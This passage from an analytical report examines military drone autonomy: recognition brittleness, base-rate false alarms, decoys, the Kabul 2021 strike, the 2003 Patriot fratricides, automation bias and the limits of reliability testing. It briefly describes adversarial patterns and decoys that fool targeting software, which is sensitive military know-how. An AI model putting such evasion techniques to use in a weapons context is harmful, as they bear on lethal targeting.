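People chose the petrol station and the kinds of object to attack, and the software chose one object among those it found there, so the headline of Meduza's *NYT* (2026) overstates the drone's autonomy by calling it "fully autonomous". The software probably chose the propane tanks, but the drone failed to get round a building and hit the wall, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ's *Savaş alanında korkutan milat*. So the recognition may have worked as intended while the steering failed. Even perfect recognition would not have protected the civilians,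 because the software's designers had made a petrol station's gas tanks a target.

### Why learned recognition is brittle

Brittleness is a sharp fall in performance when conditions differ from those a system was designed, trained or tested for. It affects independent search most because of how the software learns. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the software labels most of the example images correctly, without anyone defining what a tank is. If most of the tanks in the examples stand on mud and most of the tractors on grass, the software may partly learn to tell mud from grass, and no one will notice until it has to identify a tank on grass.

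Target lock compares images taken a fraction of a second apart, usually of the same object in the same light. Visual navigation may compare images taken months apart, but they show the same place. Independent search has to recognize a vehicle that isn't in the examples it was given, in a different place, even if the vehicle is damaged, painted or covered with nets. It also has to reject everything else in view, including objects that engineers did not think to include in the examples.

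In an early example, a US Air Force experiment disclosed in 2021 tested software that had learned to find a missile from images taken at a slanting angle. When testers gave it images of several missiles from almost directly above, it was right only about 25 per cent of the time, although its confidence was 90 per cent, according to Patrick Tucker's report for Defense One, *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Recognition software has improved a great deal since then, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems, but the mismatch between confidence and accuracy matters for any weapon that attacks when its confidence score passes a threshold.

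An enemy can also create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. Trend's *Terminátor sa pozerá. Je nutné začať s vývojom protiopatrení voči AI*, a Slovak article from August 2025, describes patterns and stickers that make software mislabel an object or miss it against its background. According to the article, recognition could fall below 1 per cent for objects that people can see plainly. That seems to be a best case for the camouflage. Such a pattern is easier to design with a copy of the drone's software, and it would also have to work in infrared and on radar if the drone used those sensors.

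Western drones have also failed in Ukraine, though reports seldom separate poor recognition from other causes. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Ukrainian soldiers had stopped using Anduril's Altius in 2024, after the drones crashed and missed their targets. A drone can miss because of jammed navigation, a flight-control fault or bad recognition, so the Altius case is weak evidence about target recognition.

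### False alarms when targets are rare

Even in familiar conditions, a recogniser that looks accurate can be wrong most of the time when it raises an alarm. Suppose it detects 95 per cent of targets and wrongly flags 2 per cent of other objects. A drone flies over 1,000 objects, of which 10 are targets:

targets flagged = 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

other objects flagged = 0.02 × 990 = 19.8

share of flags that are right = 9.5 / (9.5 + 19.8) = 32 per cent

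About two-thirds of the objects the drone flags are not targets but things such as tractors, buses or burnt-out trucks. Although it finds 95 per cent of targets, it would probably attack the wrong object if it attacked the first one it flagged.

The result depends heavily on how common targets are. The next table uses the same recogniser and 1,000 objects each time.

| Targets among 1,000 objects | Targets flagged | Other objects flagged | Share of flags that are right |
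|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 20 | 5% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| 100 | 95 | 18 | 84% |
| 500 | 475 | 10 | 98% |

The last row resembles a military airfield, and the top two rows resemble a public road behind the front. A test on a range where half the objects are tanks would therefore be a very misleading guide to how the same drone would behave on that road. For 90 per cent of its flags to be right with 10 targets among 1,000 objects, the recogniser could wrongly flag only about one harmless object in 940, instead of one in 50.

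If fog or an unfamiliar camera angle lowers detection to 60 per cent and raises the false-alarm rate to 5 per cent, a drone that scans 10 targets and about 1,000 other objects will flag 6 of the targets and about 50 of the other objects. Only about 11 per cent of its flags will be correct. Engineers can require a higher confidence score before an attack, which reduces false alarms but makes the drone miss more targets.

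Target lock largely avoids this problem because an operator has already picked one object out of the thousand, so the software never has to judge the others.

### Decoys on the road to Crimea

A recogniser is likely to flag decoys as targets. In November 2026, Russian troops were placing pickup trucks with uniformed mannequins and dummy machine guns along roads in occupied Ukraine, according to UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories*. The displays imitate the mobile teams that shoot at drones. Ukraine had been attacking trucks and fuel tankers on the highway to Crimea since May, and Russian military bloggers said its Hornet-2 drones could identify targets by themselves.

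If the Russians add 20 dummies to the thousand objects in the example and the recogniser flags 80 per cent of them, it produces 16 more false alarms, and the share of its flags that are correct falls from 32 to 21 per cent. Each time a dummy draws a strike, it also uses up a drone, which may be worth more than a dummy made from an old pickup and a mannequin.

UNN found no reliable data on whether the mannequins work. Russian troops' use of them shows that the troops think drones might attack the mannequins, which could be true whether software or a person chooses the target. Yeniçağ reports that petrol stations in Zaporizhzhia now screen their gas tanks with plastic sheets hung at different angles to mislead the cameras. The sheets cost very little, but nobody has published evidence that they work either.

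### The attack on Kyiv of 2 December 2026

Russia attacked Kyiv with jet-powered drones in daylight on 2 December 2026. Ukraine's Air Force counted 35 between 7:00 and 18:30, nearly all heading for Kyiv, according to UNN's *Russia launched about 30 jet-powered drones at Kyiv* (2026). Most resembled the Geran-5, which flies much like a cruise missile. The emergency service reported ten deaths that evening; the mayor reported nine. Infokava's *Russian daytime jet-drone attack on Kyiv kills 10, damages German embassy* lists damage in seven districts, including at the National Opera and the German embassy.

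Serhiy Beskrestnov, the adviser to Ukraine's president who had warned about the Molniya drones, offered an explanation the same day. He said that one jamming system over Kyiv stops Shaheds, the Iranian-designed family that includes Russia's Gerans, from using satellite navigation, and that another blocks those under radio control. He said the drones that still got through relied on onboard guidance and were hitting the city "practically 'at random'" (translation from UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*). NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) also reports him saying that after losing remote guidance, these drones normally search for a target until they run out of fuel, but that Russia used a different algorithm that day.

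No independent source appears to have confirmed this. Beskrestnov inferred the drones' guidance method from what the jammers block and where the drones came down. He knows the subject well, but he had a reason to stress that Ukraine's own jammers had worked and that Ukraine needed imported missiles to stop the rest.

The scattered damage could have other causes. The Air Force said that an unspecified number of drones it had shot down fell on the city, so part of the pattern may reflect where Ukrainian fire hit them. The drones could also have navigated by camera to targets that planners had chosen, which would defeat both kinds of jamming without requiring the drones to search for targets. El Balad's *بعد تضرر 4 مبان دبلوماسية.. هل تستهدف روسيا السفارات الأجنبية في أوكرانيا؟* reports that Mykhailo Samus, who heads a research group in Kyiv, said both sides increasingly use image matching on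 long-range drones. It also reports that Beskrestnov himself mentioned newer Russian models with visual navigation.

Isabelle Labeyrie contradicted him more directly in a 2026 article for the French public broadcaster franceinfo. She wrote that the latest Gerans are controlled by satellite, resist jamming and can switch to new targets in flight, so they do not come down in random places. She named no source for these claims.

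In Omni's *Experter*, a Swedish news summary, experts and diplomats say the recent damage to several embassies was no accident. The Institute for the Study of War says Russian commanders are increasingly willing to accept the risk to diplomatic missions, according to UA.News' *Russia reacted cynically to the threat against diplomatic missions in Kyiv* (2026). Germany's ambassador said nobody had established whether the strike near his embassy was deliberate, h.ua reported on 3 December. These accounts don't establish how the drones were guided, because a commander who accepts damage to embassies could send either kind.

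Investigators could test Beskrestnov's claim by examining an unexploded drone's computer, as they did with the drones found around Zaporizhzhia. A list of object types and a large search area would support the claim, while a stored route ending at a particular building would count against it. Even if the claim were supported, the strikes would have seemed random only to people on the ground, since the software would have attacked whatever gave it the best match.

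If he is right, the jamming may have protected the buildings that Russian planners wanted to hit, but it also caused the drones to strike elsewhere in a crowded city.

### Retraining, combined sensors and decoys that fool people

Engineers can retrain recognition software quickly, so a particular trick may not work for long. Once they have pictures of a mannequin on a pickup, they can label them as decoys, add them to the training examples and send out new software. They can also generate examples on a computer. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at Kharkiv's aviation institute, told the New York Times that the software in the Zaporizhzhia module had been trained in virtual reality.

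However, developers can retrain the software only if they find out that it failed. A drone that attacks a dummy after losing its link destroys itself without sending back a picture, so its crew may record a hit on a real target. Drones already in storage or at the front also keep the old software until someone updates them. The enemy can change the decoy again in an afternoon, so quick retraining shortens each period of failure but doesn't prevent new ones.

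Combining sensors can help more. Suppose the drone also has an infrared camera whose software detects 95 per cent of targets and wrongly flags 2 per cent of other objects, and the drone attacks only if both sensors flag the same object. If their errors are independent, both will flag, on average, about 9 of the 10 targets and only 0.4 of the 990 other objects. The share of flags that are correct rises from 32 to 96 per cent.

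It is optimistic to assume that the two cameras' errors are independent. A bus with a warm engine may look like an army truck in both cameras' images. If the infrared camera wrongly confirms half of the first camera's false alarms, about 10 harmless objects are still flagged, and only 48 per cent of the flags are correct. Decoy makers can also try to fool both sensors. Focus's *Война муляжей и мистификаций* (2025), a translation of an article by the American journalist Peter Suciu, mentions dummy tanks that move and give off realistic heat. An extra sensor also adds weight and cost to a drone that its users expect to lose.

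Decoys fool people too. Suciu describes the inflatable tanks that helped convince German commanders in 1944 that the Allies would land near Calais, and the plywood howitzers that Ukrainian volunteers can assemble in minutes. Russia has wasted attack drones on such dummies. An operator watching a blurred video for a few seconds may do no better than software, and operators make mistakes of their own.

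Some tricks fool only the software or only the operator. A strange pattern painted on a truck may hide it from software but make it more conspicuous to a person. Drones with the same software will all tend to make the same mistake, while an operator who discovers a dummy can warn other crews by radio. If the video is still arriving, an operator can also ask why a machine-gun crew hasn't moved for two hours.

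## What a distant operator adds and how operators fail

As long as the video feed works, an operator can use knowledge that the drone's software lacks. If scouts report a truck full of soldiers but the camera shows people unloading school bags, a person can work out that the report was wrong, even without training on that mistake. The operator can also notice that an order no longer fits because the tanks it targeted have left and a bus has parked in their place. They can consult a patrol on the ground or a military lawyer, and they can call off the attack.

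Clark thought that a remote operator would restore some of the flexibility an aircraft loses with its pilot, but that it would "not be the same as having a man on the scene". The operator sees only the sensor data that the link transmits, while a pilot overhead can glance at the next street or feel the aircraft shake. But people on the scene also make mistakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US pilot fired on an American air defence battery after mistaking it for an enemy one, according to the Defense Science Board (2005).

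Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who ran a laboratory on humans and automation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, noted that distance has one advantage, because lawyers, politicians and commanders can all watch the same video and agree on a decision. But in *Unmanned Robotics & New Warfare*, Cummings (2010) also warned that the speed of these networks left less time for second thoughts. Finding a suspect, identifying them and authorising an attack had once taken days or weeks, but now took minutes or hours. She added that people use deadly force more readily at a distance.

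### A narrow view

A camera that shows detail covers little ground:

width of view = 2 × distance × tangent of half the viewing angle

From 5 km away, a camera with a viewing angle of 1 degree covers a strip about 87 metres wide. If the picture is 1,280 pixels across, each pixel covers about 7 cm, so a person seen from above is roughly seven pixels wide. At 10 degrees the camera covers 875 metres, but a person is less than one pixel wide. An operator using the narrow view can't see somebody standing 50 metres from the target, who could reach it on foot in about half a minute.

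Steering a drone's camera is easier than interpreting what it shows. In an experiment in Cummings' laboratory, people who had never flown a drone trained for three minutes and then controlled one with an iPhone. Many of them steered it well enough to read the 20/30 line of an eye chart, slightly larger than the line for normal sight, through its webcam. Reading the chart did not require them to interpret ambiguous behavior, such as a man putting containers into a car.

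### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

Three days after an attack at Kabul's airport killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghans, a US drone strike in the city killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The strike team worked from Qatar, according to Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*. The team kept receiving video and the missile hit the car they had chosen, but the driver they had followed, Zamarai Ahmadi, was an aid worker.

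General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded US forces in the region, described the day at a press briefing transcribed in CENTCOM's *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command* (2021). In the 36 hours before the strike, the team had received more than 60 reports of imminent threats, some of them contradictory. Several mentioned a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in Kabul. At 8:52 a.m., a white Corolla stopped at a compound that the Americans linked to ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State. As many as six Reapers were watching the compound that morning, and the team followed the car for the next eight hours.

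| What the team saw | How the team understood it | What investigators later concluded |
|---|---|---|
| A white Corolla at the suspect compound | The car from the intelligence reports | The intelligence was wrong about this car |
| Men unloading bags and jugs at another compound, just as a report said an ISIS-K leader was dropping off supplies | A delivery for an attack | The compound included an aid organisation's office |
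| Men loading the boot | Explosives | The contents were no danger to US forces |
| A man walking up to the parked car | An accomplice | He was a civilian |
| A large fireball after the missile hit | Explosives in the car | Most likely a propane tank behind the car |

Eight hours of watching added little because most of these events would look much the same whether or not the driver was a bomber. Suppose, for illustration, that the odds that a car is carrying a bomb start at 1 to 20, and the team sees five suspicious events. If each event is only a third more likely with a bomber than with an ordinary driver, the odds rise by a factor of (4/3)⁵, or about 4.2, and the chance of a bomb is 17 per cent. If the team wrongly treats each event as four times more likely with a bomber, the factor is 4⁵, or 1,024, and the team puts the chance at 98 per cent, a figure that more hours of video would only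 raise.

This tendency to interpret new evidence as support for an existing belief is called confirmation bias. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people for the official inquiry, 22 of whom had taken part in the strike. He blamed execution errors combined with confirmation bias and poor communication, but found no violation of law, according to the Department of Defense's summary, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021). Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes him as calling the strike an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people. Extra viewers may have added little protection because they had started from the same reports and expected to see the same thing.

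The team had much less time to check for bystanders than to watch the car. The Corolla backed into its last compound at 4:51 p.m., and the missile struck at 4:53. The team chose that moment because the car had stopped, and it set the missile to explode inside the car to limit harm to anyone nearby. The team reported two adult men at the scene. According to CBS News, the footage showed a child in the compound two minutes before the launch, but nobody noticed until investigators reviewed it.

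McKenzie said the strike was not rushed, but later in the same briefing he said his forces lacked the time to study the target's normal pattern of life. Both can be true, since the team had hours to watch one car but not the days needed to learn the driver's routine. Said warned against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes from a "very unique" case. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* disagrees and says the case raises basic questions about how the US chooses targets. One strike can't show how often such mistakes happen, but confirmation bias can also occur when no airport is under threat. In a place with fewer journalists, the first official account might have stood. According to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023), the military knew of civilian casualties by 2 a.m. the next day, but the Pentagon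 did not officially acknowledge the deaths until mid-September.

### Fatigue, boredom and several aircraft at once

Operators can miss a rare event even when they are rested. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the US Army's air defence centre, asked researchers how crews could be alert at the right moment in a job of "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". His question reached John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on air defence systems since the 1970s. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) calls sustained vigilance over an automated system an unrealistic demand. He writes that watching for something that hardly ever happens is hard mental work, and that people check less after a long run without errors.

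According to the Defense Science Board, about 60 Patriot batteries spent 30 days of the Iraq war defending against nine ballistic missiles. If a different battery engaged each missile, a battery could expect one engagement in 200 days. Shorter shifts would reduce fatigue, but engagements would be just as rare.

A person who supervises several aircraft has the opposite problem, because two of them may need a decision at once. In the plans Clark described, one operator would supervise four to six aircraft. Suppose each aircraft needs attention for a certain share of the time, independently of the others. When one aircraft needs a decision, the chance that at least one of the others also needs one is:

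chance of a clash = 1 − (1 − share of time)^(number of aircraft − 1)

| Aircraft per operator | Each needs attention 10% of the time | Each needs attention 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 30% |
| 4 | 27% | 66% |
| 6 | 41% | 83% |

An operator could manage six aircraft on a quiet patrol and lose track of them over a defended target. The formula also overestimates how many aircraft an operator can manage in combat, because one air defence battery can threaten all six in the same minute. Software could rank the decisions by urgency, but the operator would then rely on that ranking to decide which aircraft can wait.

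Giving operators more information doesn't necessarily help them. Cummings wrote that the US military already had more sensor data than it could handle, and that researchers had not yet worked out how to reduce it to what a person needs when deciding on an attack.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a ground-based US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its crews do the same kind of supervision as drone operators, but they work close to the radar instead of over a long control link. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if a person authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless a person stops it, which is human-on-the-loop control. Its manufacturer, Raytheon, has described the system as automated with a "man-in-the-loop" override, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*.

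Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s defence system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, crews had guidance not to use automatic mode. They used it in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for people to handle each step. Hawley says the Army came home with far too much trust in the mode. He warned of the danger in a 1992 paper, with no effect.

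On 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. A missile from the battery killed both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes:

- The software's description of an anti-radiation missile covered many types from around the world, and a descending Tornado fitted it. The inquiry board thought it should have covered only the threat from Iraq.
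- The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had a fault that the crew didn't know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification signal.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace.
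- The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not concentrated on spotting false alarms.

The board wrote that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and Patriot would probably have reclassified it. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American inquiry concluded the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The shootdown is therefore a poor example of carelessness, since it happened because the crew followed the procedures.

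Commanders then tried to give people a chance to check a target before Patriot fired. They left the system in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby, so that it couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready. Soon afterwards, radio interference made a false ballistic missile appear on a radar screen. The officer in charge at the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer wanted only to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that batteries in automatic mode would fire as soon as a launcher was ready. A Patriot missile flew towards the false target, switched on its own radar, detected a US Navy F-18 and hit it, killing the pilot.

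An Army board wanted to reprimand the officer for not stopping the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair because the board was judging in hindsight and the officer had done what the Army trained people to do. *Machine Failing* (2024) puts more weight on how Patriot was developed, because the contractors who wrote its software had too little contact with the soldiers who would use it. The explanations are compatible, since better training might have helped the officer remember the mode, and better software would not have turned "ready" into "fire".

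Patriot performed well against real missiles. It engaged all nine that threatened the areas it defended, and the Defense Science Board counted eight certain successes and one probable one. But it also shot down two friendly aircraft, so 2 of its 11 engagements were mistakes. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in those weeks, and so many batteries were watching that Patriot could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If it made two million observations, two shootdowns would be an error rate of one in a million. When real targets are rare, even a low error rate can make a large share of engagements mistaken, and the same problem affects a drone searching a road. An operator who has seen the system classify thousands of aircraft correctly has good reason to trust its next classification, even if that one is wrong.

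### Automation bias

Automation bias means accepting a machine's advice without checking it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the design of a system's controls and displays can contribute to this bias even among highly trained users such as pilots, so experience alone does not prevent it.

The bias can cancel most of the benefit of having a person review the flags. The recogniser in the earlier example flags 9.5 real targets and 19.8 harmless objects per thousand objects. Suppose an operator reviews each flag and approves 95 per cent of the real targets.

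| Share of false alarms the operator rejects | Real targets attacked | Harmless objects attacked | Share of attacks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.0 | 2.0 | 82% |
| 50% | 9.0 | 9.9 | 48% |
| 10% | 9.0 | 17.8 | 34% |

Without an operator, 32 per cent of attacks would be right. An operator who rejects only a tenth of the false alarms barely improves on that, even though every row counts as human-in-the-loop control. A speaker quoted by Breaking Defense (2017) said that an inattentive supervisor produces "the illusion of human judgment".

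Automation bias only partly explains why the Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down the Tornado. The crew queried the aircraft's transponder and got no reply, which was consistent with the system's classification, and they had few other ways to check in the minute available. The Kabul team had hours, and its error began with human analysts who believed a report about a white car. Telling operators to distrust software would have helped the Patriot crew somewhat, but it would not have helped the Kabul team.

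### Why accident rates don't settle the question

Aircraft losses seem to be a more objective measure of remote control than targeting decisions. US forces usually count serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours and assign causes to them. Cummings wrote in 2010 that pilot error accounted for roughly half of all Predator accidents. She blamed the Air Force's practice of letting pilots fly by joystick despite the delay in the link, while Army operators gave commands by pointing and clicking. She didn't say which years or how many accidents the figure covered. The figure is also out of date, because the Air Force had just ordered fully automatic take-offs and landings when she wrote.

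The share of accidents due to pilot error also doesn't show how often pilots cause accidents. If an uncrewed fleet has 10 accidents per 100,000 flight hours, half of them due to pilot error, and a crewed fleet has 2, with 80 per cent due to pilot error, then pilots cause 5 accidents per 100,000 hours in the uncrewed fleet and 1.6 in the crewed one. The crewed fleet's rate of pilot-error accidents is less than a third of the uncrewed fleet's, even though pilot error accounts for a larger share of its accidents.

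Comparing rates per hour would be better but could still mislead, because surveillance drones stay up much longer on each flight than fighters. Suppose both crash once in 10,000 landings and at no other time. A drone whose flights last 20 hours makes 5,000 landings in 100,000 hours and crashes 0.5 times on average. A fighter whose flights last two hours makes 50,000 landings in the same time and crashes 5 times on average. The fighter's hourly crash rate is ten times higher, though the risk at each landing is the same.

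Other differences make remotely piloted aircraft look less safe. Clark expected commanders to take risks with unmanned aircraft that would be imprudent with a pilot on board, and designers to save money by building them for fewer flights. If such aircraft crash more often, the cause may be a cheaper engine or a more dangerous mission. New aircraft types also tend to have more accidents in their first years, so a new drone fleet would compare poorly with fighters that have flown for decades.

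Sorting accidents into human error, mechanical failure and lost links solves some of these problems, but many accidents fit more than one category. The 2018 loss of a Global Hawk off Spain involved a mechanical fault, an incomplete mission plan and a gap in pilot training. If a fire causes a Predator to lose its link and investigators record only the lost link, the record omits the cause.

A fairer test would compare the two services, which Cummings says flew the same vehicles. Investigators could calculate accidents per landing and per hour under joystick and point-and-click control, then adjust for weather and mission. These rates would measure only how well people fly by remote control, not how well they choose targets, because a flight in which a drone attacks the wrong car and lands safely would still count as accident-free.

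### When approval is a real check

Hawley writes that for roughly 20 years before 2017, systems such as Patriot had to operate under "positive human control", a requirement that nobody had clearly defined. Having a "warm body" at the controls was often enough to satisfy it.

An operator's approval can prevent an error only if the operator has evidence that the machine has not already used. The Patriot crew needed the second identification code and a working connection to battalion headquarters. A drone operator needs to see video of the object and its surroundings, not just a box labeled "truck".

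The operator also needs enough time to use that evidence, counted from when the relevant facts become visible. At Kabul, the eight hours spent following the car did not count towards checking the courtyard. A team could require a new check for bystanders after the target's last move, with one person searching only for them. Said made similar but less specific recommendations, including procedures against confirmation bias, better information sharing during missions, and a review of how teams check for civilians. One way to counter confirmation bias would be to assign someone to argue that the target is innocent, and to withhold the intelligence reports from that person until they have described what they see.

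Refusing a strike must be as easy as approving one. If the operator does not respond, the weapon should not fire, and a command to prepare should never also be a command to attack. Commanders also have to accept that a cautious operator will sometimes let a real target go.

Training has to include cases where the machine is wrong. Hawley recommends replacing repeated drills with hard cases that teach crews when to trust a system and when to question it. After 2003 the Army added incidents like the two shootdowns to its training, but he reports that similar errors still occurred in tests of later software, especially when events departed from the script. Commanders could test this training by inserting false targets into exercises and counting how many the crews reject. A crew that approves nearly all of them is not checking the targets, even if it follows the procedure carefully.

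After the F-18's loss, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. That protected friendly aircraft, but Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone could obtain permission. He accepts that people have to let the system fire by itself against many missiles at once. Their main decision is then whether to switch on automatic mode beforehand, with friendly aircraft in the sky.

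## Verifying behaviour before and during war

A commander deciding beforehand whether to switch on an automatic mode needs to know how often it will make a mistake. Verification produces evidence that a system will behave as specified, and validation checks whether the specification suits the real task. The Global Hawk that executed a planned command to taxi at 287 km/h would have passed verification, but its mission plan would have failed validation.

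### What testers have to show

For a programmed aircraft, testers have to check every branch of the software against the written plan, and planners have to show that the plan makes sense.

Software that learned from examples has no written steps that testers can check its behaviour against. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes the behaviour of autonomous aircraft as "logical, but not always predictable", because people set the task and the aircraft works out how to do it. An unexpected route isn't necessarily a fault, so testers must decide beforehand which results they will accept, such as staying inside the search area and not attacking ambulances. They must then measure how often the aircraft achieves those results in snow, at dusk and against camouflage, with targets as rare among harmless objects as they will be in use.

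In a remotely piloted aircraft, the operator, the link and the lost-link routine can each pass separate tests but fail together. Suppose an operator approves a strike, then sees a child just as the link fails. The outcome depends on whether the order to stop got through and on what the routine does with an approval the aircraft has already received. If the link fails on one flight in 50, 1,000 ordinary flights will include only about 20 failures, few of them at such a moment. Testers should therefore cut the link on purpose, without warning the crew, at the worst moments: during the dive, just after an approval, and while the pilot is rewriting the lost-link routine.

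### How many missions a test needs

Suppose an army wants to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 missions end in a failure, such as a crash or an attack on the wrong object. If each mission fails with probability p, independently of the others, then:

chance of n missions without a failure = (1 − p)ⁿ

For 95 per cent confidence, the test must be long enough that an aircraft failing once in 1,000 missions would get through it without a failure no more than 5 per cent of the time:

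n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2

The test therefore takes 2,995 missions without a failure. The number needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate, so demonstrating a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many missions.

| Failure rate to rule out | Missions needed without a failure | Time at ten missions a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 7 months |
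| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | Almost 6 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 57 years |

If one mission fails, the army needs about 4,740 missions in all to support the same claim. The test also rejects some good aircraft. A drone that fails on average once in 10,000 missions is ten times better than required, but it has a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure in 2,995 missions.

Test missions have to resemble real ones. Thirty yes-or-no conditions, such as snow on the ground, jammed satellite navigation or a bus beside the target, give 2³⁰ combinations, or about 1.07 billion. A simulator that ran one combination per second would take 34 years to run them all.

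Testers don't have to run every combination of the 30 conditions. Eight suitably chosen runs can include every combination of settings for any two of them. But these runs could easily miss a fault that appears only when snow, low sun and a lost position fix coincide. They could also miss an intermittent fault, since they give it few chances to occur.

### Butler and Finelli's argument

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, presents the best-known argument about the limits of such testing. It concerns software whose failure could kill people, such as an airliner's flight controls. Designers typically aim for a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion per mission. At one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, the average time to a failure is ten billion hours. Testers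 running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years, on average, to see one failure.

Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. One is to predict a program's final failure rate from how quickly the rate falls as programmers find and repair faults. In an experiment they cite, one program's failures fell from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent as programmers removed faults. If that trend continued, the program would become reliable enough after they had removed 23 faults, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

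The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the output that most versions agree on. This multiplies reliability only if the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli argued that no feasible experiment could show that they do when failures are so rare.

Their argument doesn't rule out testing a cheap attack drone. They call a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 per hour "low reliability", so a drone that fails once in 1,000 one-hour missions is at the edge of that category. Flying 2,995 test missions is expensive but possible. Testing becomes difficult again when an army flies many missions or can tolerate very few failures. At 100,000 missions a year, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means 100 failures. The army would need about 300,000 test missions without a failure to show that the average is below one a year.

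A low failure rate per mission also requires a far lower error rate per decision. A camera that takes 25 pictures a second produces 90,000 in an hour. If a single misread picture were enough to cause a failure, the software could misread no more than about one in 90 million to keep failures below 1 in 1,000 one-hour missions. Software that acts only after reading several pictures the same way can tolerate many more errors, provided that it doesn't misread them all in the same way.

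Others have reached similar but less sweeping conclusions. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, found that engineers can scientifically justify claims of only "relatively modest" reliability. Ashmore (2014), writing from Britain's defence laboratory, argued in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He warned that developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk where measurement is possible. For a small drone that a unit can fly thousands of times, his advice seems more useful than a general conclusion that measurement is hopeless.

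### Why war breaks the calculation

The calculation assumes that the test missions are a fair sample of future ones, but in war the enemy chooses many of the conditions. Suppose a drone's only fault is that it attacks a certain decoy half the time, and the decoy appears in 1 of every 1,000 test missions. The failure rate in testing is then 1 in 2,000, and the drone has a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 missions without a failure. If the enemy discovers the weakness and places the decoy on 40 per cent of real missions, the drone fails in 20 per cent of them, even though its software hasn't changed.

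An enemy who knows how a test works can exploit it. *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen* (Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris, 2025) considers aircraft that check their own sensor data for signs of deception. It warns that if the US standardised these checks, Chinese forces could learn how to fool them. Keeping the checks secret and varying them would help, but would also make the tests harder for outsiders to repeat.

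The calculation also counts each mission as independent. Fifty drones launched on the same night with the same software face the same weather and the same defences, so they tend to fail together. A standard approximation for grouped samples multiplies the required number by:

1 + (group size − 1) × correlation

With groups of 50 and a correlation of only 0.1, the multiplier is 5.9, and 2,995 missions become about 17,700.

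Frequent software changes also make verification difficult. A fleet that flies 500 comparable missions a week needs six weeks to test one version to the 1-in-1,000 standard, yet Secret, the Ukrainian electronic warfare officer, has seen Russian drones change overnight. An army that waits for the full test flies software the enemy has had six weeks to study. Otherwise, it must rely on tests of an earlier version. Even a small update to learned software needs a broad retest, because training it to reject mannequins can also change how it labels tractors.

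Missing records may be the hardest problem to correct. Suppose an army flies 3,000 missions. In 2,400 of them the aircraft stays in contact and does not fail, and in the other 600 it loses contact and leaves no record. The 2,400 missions support a claim that fewer than 1 in 800 fail while the link works, but they provide no evidence about the 600 in which the onboard software worked alone. If 30 of those aircraft attacked the wrong object, the failure rate across all missions was 1 in 100. A second drone that films the attack could recover some of the evidence, if its own video reaches the operators.

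### Simulation and formal proof

Simulation makes thousands of test runs practical and lets testers try events too dangerous to stage, such as a fire during a landing. It shows how the software behaves in the simulated world, but not whether the real world differs in some way that matters, such as how radar signals scatter off wet leaves. Faster computers don't remove that uncertainty. Butler and Finelli add that a person or program has to judge whether the software's output was right in each run, which can take longer than the run itself.

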